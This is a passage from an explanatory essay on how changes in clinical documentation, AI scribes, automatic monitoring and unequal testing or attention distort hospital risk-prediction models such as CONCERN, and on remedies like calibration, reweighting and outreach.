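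The AUROC of one type of model, a random forest, fell by 0.29. When clinical experts grouped the old and new codes into 68 categories, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate, it fell by only 0.06. So most of the loss came from the renaming, which affected measurements of the patient as well as traces of care.

In the same records, entries under one code for average blood pressure suddenly became more frequent from 2004. This change in a process feature doesn't establish that any model became less accurate, because a model might give that feature little weight, or the extra entries might be for the same patients as before.

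Accuracy can also hold up well when practice changes. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a University of Michigan model that predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.778 on records from 2019–20 and 0.767 on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, during the pandemic, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189.

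To find the cause, the researchers later extracted the same year's data again from the hospital's research archive. Any difference between the live and archived data for the same patients must come from the data systems, while a difference between two years in the archive reflects changes in patients and care. They attributed most of the gap to the data systems. The archive received entries between a day and a week late, after further processing, whereas the live system needed them within eight hours.

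This result comes from one model at one hospital, and the earlier year probably included the start of the pandemic, so it doesn't show that changes in care are harmless. But it is a good reason not to blame clinicians' habits for every fall in performance. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that the news outlet STAT found the Epic sepsis model's accuracy had dropped over time, and attributes the drop to changes in the patients during the pandemic.

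Testing at new sites can reveal larger problems. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* used 13 datasets that included scans, heart tracings and discharge summaries. Ordinary testing overstated accuracy on outside data by an average of 20%. The researchers attribute this to models learning shortcuts from how hospitals acquired the data. For example, patients with suspected lung scarring may get a special scan to confirm it, so the type of scan shows what the doctor suspected. This example is closer to the problem with test orders, although most of the data were images and recordings.

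### A test on weekends

To isolate a change in test ordering, researchers would ideally compare different ordering habits at the same hospital with the same software. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) approximated this in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* by comparing weekdays with weekends. They use the term *clinical presence shift* for a change in which measurements staff take and when. Such a shift can alter the recorded data and how they relate to the outcome, even if the patients' underlying condition is unchanged.

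The study used laboratory tests from the first day of 31,692 intensive care stays. Among patients who survived, those who arrived at a weekend had fewer kinds of test than those who arrived on a weekday. The researchers trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. They measured accuracy with the C-index, a version of the AUROC that accounts for when patients die. The *transfer loss* is the difference in C-index between the two sets of models.

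| Information the model used | Transfer loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Latest results only | 0.015 (0.009) |
| Latest results and number of tests | 0.017 (0.010) |
| Sequence of results, ignoring timing and gaps | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Sequence of results with timing and gaps | 0.011 (0.009) |
| The same, also trained to predict the next tests | 0.011 (0.009) |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the ordering pattern makes models transfer worse. The table supports this only weakly, because the differences between models are smaller than their standard deviations. But it does count against the common assumption that deleting the timing of tests makes a model safer. The remaining test results still depend on whom doctors chose to test, as in the troponin example.

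The move from weekday to weekend is also a mild change in how staff work. The same laboratory runs the tests, many of the same doctors order them, and the hospital's policies are probably similar. A rule that every patient must have a given test would be a much harder trial of the link.

### When software writes the notes

Note length is changing quickly because clinicians have started to use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Scribes made notes longer in some studies and shorter in others.

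*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (2025) compared the records of 92 clinicians in the three months before and after they got an AI scribe. Average note length rose about 5%, from 4,326 to 4,548 characters, while time spent on notes fell. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025), a review of six studies, also found that notes got longer in some cases, by 30 to 50 words or by 542 characters.

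*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) found the opposite in an emergency department. Notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for the patient's age, urgency and other factors. In the same study, notes were longer for more urgent patients and for those with more diagnoses, which is some direct evidence that note length can reflect severity.

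Notes grew by about 68 characters for each year of the patient's age, so using a scribe shortened a note by as much as a ten-year difference in age. The part of the department mattered more, with notes from outside the main area between 1,727 and 3,502 characters shorter, even after the same adjustment. A model that treated length as a sign of severity without accounting for area could underrate the severity of those patients' conditions.

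Notes written with a scribe also varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 5,048 characters, compared with 8,608 for notes written without one. If scribes make notes more uniform, length may distinguish less well between patients. But the difference could have other causes, such as a few extremely long notes in the group without scribes.

These measurements describe note length, and none of them shows that a risk model lost accuracy. The average changes are small compared with the usual variation between notes, so a model that used length as one input among many might hardly be affected. To find out, a hospital would have to check whether length predicts deterioration equally well in notes written with and without a scribe.

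Uneven adoption of AI scribes could weaken the link between note length and illness more than the average change in note length does. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), only 20 of the 63 doctors with access used the tool. Two equally sick patients on the same shift could therefore have notes of different lengths just because different doctors saw them. The doctors added 18,140 words to the 44,589 that the software drafted. Those additions might reflect a doctor's thinking better than total length does, because the doctor chose to make them, but the study did not use them to predict outcomes.

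If a new template adds 1,000 characters to every note in a hospital, a simple model that gives points for length will raise every patient's score equally. The ranking will stay the same, but more patients will cross the alert threshold. If only the surgical wards adopt the template, their patients will also move up the ranking. When a doctor pastes in yesterday's note and adds to it, the note grows each day, so its length begins to measure how long the patient has been in hospital. These are predictions, and a developer should check them against the hospital's own notes.

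### Automatic vital signs and the reply from CONCERN's designers

Automatic capture could disrupt charting counts more severely. A nurse who takes a pulse every four hours makes three entries in 12 hours, and a worried nurse might make five. A monitor that files a reading every five minutes makes 144 entries in the same period. The worried nurse's two extra checks are still in the total, but a model that counts entries could no longer detect them.

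Record systems already differ widely in how much data they hold per patient. The 2021 CONCERN paper used records from two hospital sites with different software. The first had about 698 million data points for 123,981 patients (roughly 5,600 each), and the second had about 192 million for 188,512 (roughly 1,000 each). Rossetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the software. A count that looked alarming at the second site might be ordinary at the first.

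CONCERN's designers reply to such worries that they look for charting beyond what the hospital requires. They treat policies, software settings and standards of care as modifiers that a model should account for. They expect automatic monitoring to reduce manual entries and nurses to add more comments highlighting particular readings, and they say they will adapt the model as these habits change.

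Counting only the entries beyond those required removes some effects of policy. Suppose a unit requires vital signs every six hours, or twice in a 12-hour shift, and a worried nurse takes them every two hours, or six times, which makes four extra checks. If the unit starts requiring checks every two hours, a raw count would rise to six for every patient and could set off false alarms across the ward, while a count of extra checks would stay at zero for the patients nobody is worried about.

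But the worried nurse's count would also fall to zero, unless she began checking more often. The adjustment prevents the false alarms but doesn't recover the lost sign of concern. It also doesn't correct for workload, since a nurse with too many patients may have time for only the required checks, however worried she is. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that some local factors, such as how closely staff follow clinical standards, are hard to build into a model.

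Their expectation about comments is plausible, because staff have to decide to write a comment and a monitor can't do that for them. But they present it as a prediction. Testing it would mean comparing wards before and after automatic capture, to see whether comments increase and whether they predict deterioration as well as the old entries did.

### Scores that change the charting they use

A score can itself influence what staff do. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that adopting a prediction model can alter when and what clinicians record, though they did not measure this. The effect could raise a score like CONCERN. If a nurse sees a yellow icon and checks the patient more often, the additional checks could help keep the icon yellow.

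A small invented model shows how this could build up. Suppose a nurse's own worry leads to four extra checks per shift, and every two extra checks in one shift raise the score enough to prompt one more in the next. If nₜ is the number of extra checks in shift t, then

nₜ₊₁ = 4 + 0.5 nₜ

The number of extra checks per shift starts at 4, rises to 6, 7 and 7.5, and eventually settles at 8, twice what her worry alone would produce. When she stops worrying, the next three shifts still have 4, 2 and 1 extra checks. If every extra check prompted another, the number would keep growing while she worried and never fall afterwards.

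In practice, nurses would often break this cycle by looking at the patient and finding nothing wrong. Researchers could test for the cycle using CONCERN's trial, because only half of its units displayed the score. They could compare how often nurses charted in the two groups and check whether extra charting predicted deterioration equally well in both.

Feedback also makes retraining harder, because staff may prevent the bad outcome in patients the score flags. A model retrained on these patients' records could link heavy charting to fairly low risk. That would repeat the asthma mistake, in which successful treatment made a dangerous condition look harmless.

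Staff could also game the score. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might discover that a few comments beside the oxygen reading turn the icon yellow. If nurses did this only when they were worried about a patient, it would do little harm and might even make the score more informative, because the added comments would signal their concern. The signal would weaken if staff also charted more for other reasons, such as showing managers that a ward needed more nurses. Suppose a charting alert appears for 40% of patients who will deteriorate and 5% of those who won't, a likelihood ratio of 8. If strategic charting raises the 5% to 10% and the 40% stays the same, the ratio falls to 4.

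This is conjecture, and the studies described here did not observe nurses gaming a risk score. The closest evidence is research cited by Agniel and colleagues, in which payments for depression screening greatly increased recorded diagnoses. It shows incentives can change records much faster than they change patients' health, but doctors responding to payments differ from nurses trying to influence an icon.

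### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to drop the unstable feature. How much performance this loses depends on the features that remain. In Pike's intensive care data, a model without the timing and frequency of measurements had an AUROC only 0.006 lower, because it already had detailed summaries of the measurements themselves. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against changes in charting policy. A score like CONCERN, however, would lose most of its inputs.

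A developer can instead model the policy by which clinicians choose their actions. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, argue that ordinary training mixes this policy with what happens to patients. Their model has separate parts for the timing of events, the clinician's choice of action and the patient's measurements over time. The first two parts capture the old policy, and the third predicts the patient's measurements under a given sequence of actions.

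This works only under assumptions that, as Schulam and Saria acknowledge, no statistical test can confirm. One is that clinicians did not act on anything unrecorded that also predicts the patient's future. This is a serious difficulty for process features, which are attractive mainly because a doctor may have acted on signs nobody recorded, such as grey skin or confusion. The assumption holds only if doctors never do this, in which case their orders contain no private information worth using.

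A less ambitious option is to record which policy was in force. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, note that a model can adjust for changes in prescribing policy when the variable that drives those changes is observed. In the chest-pain example, the software could store whether a doctor chose the test or the rule required it. An order would then keep its likelihood ratio of 4.5 if the doctor chose it and have a ratio of 1 if the rule required it. Somebody would have to update the record whenever a policy changed, and the record can't capture informal habits.

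The model by Jeanselme and colleagues also learns how staff order tests, by predicting which tests come next and when. It was as accurate as a model that used the same inputs without this extra training, so the training seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. But the mathematical argument that the model withstands changes in how staff work applies only to extremely small changes.

Retraining on recent records is the most familiar remedy, but it can be slow to work. Nestor and colleagues retrained their models each year on all the earlier data, but most models that used the original codes did not recover quickly from the 2008 software change. One type of neural network began to recover after about two years. Mapping the old codes to the new ones worked much better than waiting for more data.

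Retraining also can't restore the information lost when everyone gets a troponin test. A retrained model will give every patient a 10% risk. Its predicted number of heart attacks will be right, but its AUROC will still be 0.5. The rule does give the hospital troponin results for the 730 patients who would previously have gone untested. A new model based on those results would probably rank patients better than the old one, if the results arrive in time for the decision.

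Whichever remedy a hospital chooses, it needs to notice the change. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend a committee that includes people who understand both the system and its clinical use, a checklist, and continuing monitoring. Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning than monitoring outcomes. Under the universal rule, the share of chest-pain patients with a troponin order would rise from 27% to 100% on the first day, long before anyone had counted enough heart attacks to see that the scores were wrong.

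## What happens to patients who receive less attention?

Even when working habits stay the same, staff may not give every patient equal attention. A process feature measures attention as well as need. Two equally sick patients can therefore get different scores because a nurse checked one more often or a doctor listened to one longer. If staff then follow the scores, the patient they had neglected will get even less of their time.

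Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented chest-pain example are split into two groups of 500, A and B, with 50 heart attacks in each. Suppose also that doctors are slower to suspect a heart attack in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Troponin orders among patients with heart attacks | 49 | 41 |
| Troponin orders among the 450 other patients | 110 | 70 |
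| Heart attacks the model expects | 58 | 42 |
| Heart attacks among patients without an order | 1 | 9 |

The totals match the original example, so the model still gives a risk of 33% to patients with an order and 1.4% to the rest, with an overall AUROC of 0.85. But it overestimates the number of heart attacks in group A and underestimates the number in group B, and nine of the ten heart attacks among patients with a low score are in group B.

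### Do equally sick patients get the same tests?

The differences in this example are deliberately large. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) measured real differences in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. The study paired visits by Black and White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, which gave 94,320 matched visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

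| Test | White patients tested, Boston | Black patients tested, Boston | Gap, Boston (points) | Gap, Ann Arbor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap in blood count orders in Boston was 9.1 points, so most of it reflected differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. The remaining gaps are small, and troponin tests were ordered slightly more often for Black patients, so a model that treated a troponin order as a sign of danger would, if anything, score them slightly higher. The researchers caution that a gap could mean too little testing in one group or too much in the other.

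Matching on the triage score could hide some unequal treatment, because a nurse might assign a less urgent score to an equally sick Black patient. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the triage score and got similar results.

In *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues studied lactate tests in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis, adjusting for severity and other illnesses. Black patients had 1.19 times White patients' odds of being tested on the first day, and the frequency of later tests did not differ clearly by race. Women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men, and privately insured patients had about 7% more than others.

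These results are fairly reassuring about lactate, but they cover only patients staff had already recognised as seriously ill. Everyone in the study was in intensive care and met the Sepsis-3 definition, so the data would not include patients in whom nobody suspected an infection. The records also came from the same Boston hospital as half of the emergency study's data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

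Notes may differ between groups in their wording as well as their length. Clinicians' unintentional judgements about race or gender can affect what they write down or leave out, according to Al-Sahab, Leviton and colleagues (2023) in *Biases in Electronic Health Records Data for Generating Real-World Evidence*. A 2025 review, *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which the odds that a patient's notes contained a negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for others. If a language model is given such notes, the writer's attitude could affect its output along with the medical facts.

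None of these studies measured how often nurses charted vital signs, which matters most for a score like CONCERN. The evidence on tests suggests modest differences that vary by test and by group, so a developer can't assume that nurses chart equally often for every group, or guess which patients they chart more often.

### A programme that used cost to stand for need

In the best-known case of unequal care distorting a health algorithm, the problem lay in what the algorithm was built to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted each patient's health care costs for the coming year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs were automatically considered for the extra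 help, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor.

The researchers studied the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

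Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were, even though the software did not use race as an input.

The study's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used each patient's actual health that year, which would not be available to a model in advance. When the researchers trained new models, the share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and 26.7%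 for one that predicted active chronic conditions. These figures better indicate what a hospital could achieve by changing what its model predicts.

The fault lay in the target, not in the inputs, which included diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. Many of these inputs record care that patients received. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers kept the inputs and replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. In national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the cost target. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The true improvement may be smaller, because only diagnosed conditions were counted.

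The gap between needing care and receiving it also affects inputs, because a test order reflects that gap just as a cost does. A good target limits the resulting error because the model learns how much weight to give the order, but that weight is an average over all patients. In the two-group example, the model underestimated the risk in group B even though the target was correct.

Doctors did little to correct the scores either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made that share 26.9%.

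### When an untested patient counts as healthy

The target can also reflect neglect when patients go untested. A diagnosis code usually means that the patient has the disease, but Al-Sahab and colleagues note that a missing code doesn't rule it out. Developers often label untested patients as negative anyway. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because clinicians' decisions determine which patients have a known outcome. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for cases in which testing rates differ between groups.

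Let Y be whether a patient has the condition, T whether anyone tested for it and L the recorded label. Let X be the patient's recorded features and G the group. If the test is perfect and untested patients count as negative, then

P(L = 1 | X, G) = P(Y = 1 | X, G) × P(T = 1 | Y = 1, X, G)

A model trained on these labels learns the true risk multiplied by the chance that a doctor tests a patient who has the condition. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with a bloodstream infection, and doctors take blood cultures from 80 of the infected patients in group A and 60 in group B. The recorded risk will be 8% in group A and 6% in group B, although the true risk is 10% in both.

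Testing the model on more of the same records would make its error look correct. A model that correctly gave both groups a 10% risk would seem to overestimate the risk, particularly in group B. If it flagged one of the 40 infected patients in group B whom doctors never tested, that would count as a false alarm, as with missed sepsis.

Among the matched Boston patients, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than White patients. If infections were equally common in both groups, and the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those performed, the records would show about 8% fewer infections in Black patients. The actual gap in recorded infections is probably smaller, because doctors presumably skip the cultures least likely to be positive.

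### Heart attacks that doctors did not look for

To find out whether untested patients were at low risk, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, took this approach to heart attacks, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Testing meant a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or heart surgery.

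The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They used only information available at the start of the visit, which excluded the emergency doctor's orders. They then looked for patients whose risk did not match the doctors' decisions.

Many low-risk patients had tests that did them little good. On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, below a commonly used limit of $150,000, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit. The cost per year of life saved was about $1.35 million in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with $46,017 in the fifth with the highest.

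Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. They tested only 38% of patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients. The researchers allowed that the model might be wrong about the rest, since a doctor might have seen something reassuring. Doctors did have useful information that the model lacked. When the researchers added heart tracings to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

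The researchers checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a serious heart event or death in that period is above 2%. In the two highest of ten risk bands, 8.3% of untested patients had such an event. Some doctors might have recognised the danger but judged the patient too frail for treatment. But doctors give a heart tracing, which is cheap, on the slightest suspicion, and the rate was still 4.3% among high-risk patients who never had one.

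Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients across shifts, because doctors tested more patients on some shifts than on others for reasons that seemed to have little to do with who arrived. High-risk patients who came during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who came during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Patients as a whole did not clearly benefit from more testing. This is strong evidence that undertesting harmed some patients, but the extent of undertesting is very uncertain. The researchers' estimates of how many more tests would be worthwhile range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number doctors already do.

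A missing test order is therefore weaker evidence that a patient is safe than it looks. The simple model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A score trained on their orders could reproduce both patterns and rate a patient with an unusual heart attack as low risk. The study did not measure whether doctors overlooked some racial groups more than others, so it is evidence only of misplaced attention in general.

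### Thin records and missed cases

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) examines how unequal care affects a model's errors. It uses surveys and health records from 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. More than half said they had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the previous year. These patients' records were less complete. For example, among patients who said they had high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47% of those who had delayed care or struggled to afford it, compared with 41% of those with standard access to care.

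The researchers then trained a model on the records of 52,046 participants to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes over two years. The inputs included numbers of procedures and medications as well as diagnoses and measurements.

| Access to care | Share of new diabetes cases flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard | 66.4% |
| Limited by cost | 58.2% |
| Delayed | 57.0% |

The AUROC did not differ significantly between these groups, so a developer who reported only that figure would have missed the gap. But the gap is less certain than the paper suggests. Only 0.6% of participants, about 310 people, developed diabetes. If the cases were spread evenly, the gap would amount to about ten patients in each group with poorer access. The published uncertainty ranges extend less than one percentage point either way, and they look far too narrow for so few cases.

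The outcome was also a recorded diagnosis, so the study has selective labels, meaning that it could not count undiagnosed cases. If people who delay care have more undiagnosed diabetes, the model may miss an even larger share of their true cases than the study measured.

### Would removing process features help?

One response to unequal attention is to train the model only on measurements of the patient. This would fix the two-group example if the remaining inputs measured both groups equally well. But it doesn't change the labels, so a model given only temperature, pulse and blood pressure would still learn that untested patients are healthy. Leaving out race doesn't solve the problem either, because other inputs can be correlated with race, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues point out.

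Removing process features can also hide gaps in a patient's record. Suppose two patients each have a last recorded pulse of 80, but a nurse took one an hour ago and the other ten hours ago. A model that isn't given the measurement times will treat both readings as equally current. If the times were included, the software could report that the second patient's risk is uncertain. Treating a long gap as proof that the patient is well would be dangerous, but a developer can avoid this by using the gap to prompt a new measurement instead of lowering the risk score.

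Physiological measurements can also be unequal. Abu Hussein and colleagues include differences in medical device performance among the forms of health disparity. If an oxygen sensor reads too high in some patients, a model based only on vital signs will underestimate their risk. A nurse who sees such a patient struggling to breathe may check him more often, and a process feature could then partly correct for the faulty reading. The correction would fail if the nurse also trusted the sensor, or if she paid less attention to the same patients.

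### Comparing the remedies

*Group-wise calibration* adjusts the scores to match the observed risk within each group. In the two-group example, it would raise the predicted risk for patients without an order from 1.4% to 2.3% in group B and lower it to 0.3% in group A. The expected number of heart attacks would then be right in both groups. But the nine heart attacks in group B would still be among 389 patients with identical scores, so the scores could not identify which patients had them.

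Calibration also can't correct a bad target. The cost algorithm was already close to calibrated by race as a predictor of cost. In the blood culture example, calibration would set group B's average risk at 6%. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, and a patient whom staff neglected because her ward was short of nurses may not belong to any of them.

CONCERN's developers reported taking a similar step. Rossetti and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they included "corrections for demographic biases" when they converted the model's output into red, yellow and green. They did not say which biases they had found or how they corrected them, and they left how they developed the score to a separate publication. To judge the correction, a hospital would need to know, for each group, what share of deteriorating patients the score flags and how often it flags patients who stay well.

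A developer can instead try to correct for undertesting in the training data, for example by giving tested patients more weight when doctors rarely test patients like them. If doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as four. This works only if, among patients with the same recorded features, the tested and untested ones are equally likely to be sick. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues warn that this is hard to guarantee, and it failed in the heart-tracing result. Doctors had left some patients untested for good reasons that were missing from the model's data, so weighting would have exaggerated those patients' risk.

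Another option is to treat untested patients as unlabelled instead of negative. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues note that many methods for doing this assume labels are missing at random, which is not true when doctors decide whom to test.

Some models represent unequal care explicitly. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (Chiang and Shanmugam, 2024) presents a model that allows for groups of patients who enter care later, get worse faster or have fewer follow-up visits at the same severity. It shows that ignoring any of these differences can bias estimates of severity. Among heart failure patients, accounting for them meaningfully changed which patients counted as high-risk. This approach suits a long illness with repeated visits better than a first visit to an emergency department, where there may be no earlier measurements to learn from.

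The third remedy is *outreach*, which means collecting more information about patients with thin records. When Zink and colleagues added conditions that patients had reported in surveys, the share of diabetes cases the model flagged among patients with cost problems rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gap with other patients largely closed. Adding data on which patients had standard access to care helped much less. The result depends on the same small number of cases, but it is plausible because patients can report diagnoses that no statistical adjustment could recover.

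Outreach takes staff time, and the researchers note that most clinics don't have this kind of survey data. Testing everyone more would also be wasteful, because many of the heart tests in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study had little value. A hospital could start with cheap steps, such as asking a patient about earlier illnesses or taking new vital signs, and save expensive tests for patients who then appear to be high-risk. On a ward, the software could withhold a green score from any patient whose last full set of vital signs was more than a few hours old, and prompt a nurse to take a new set.
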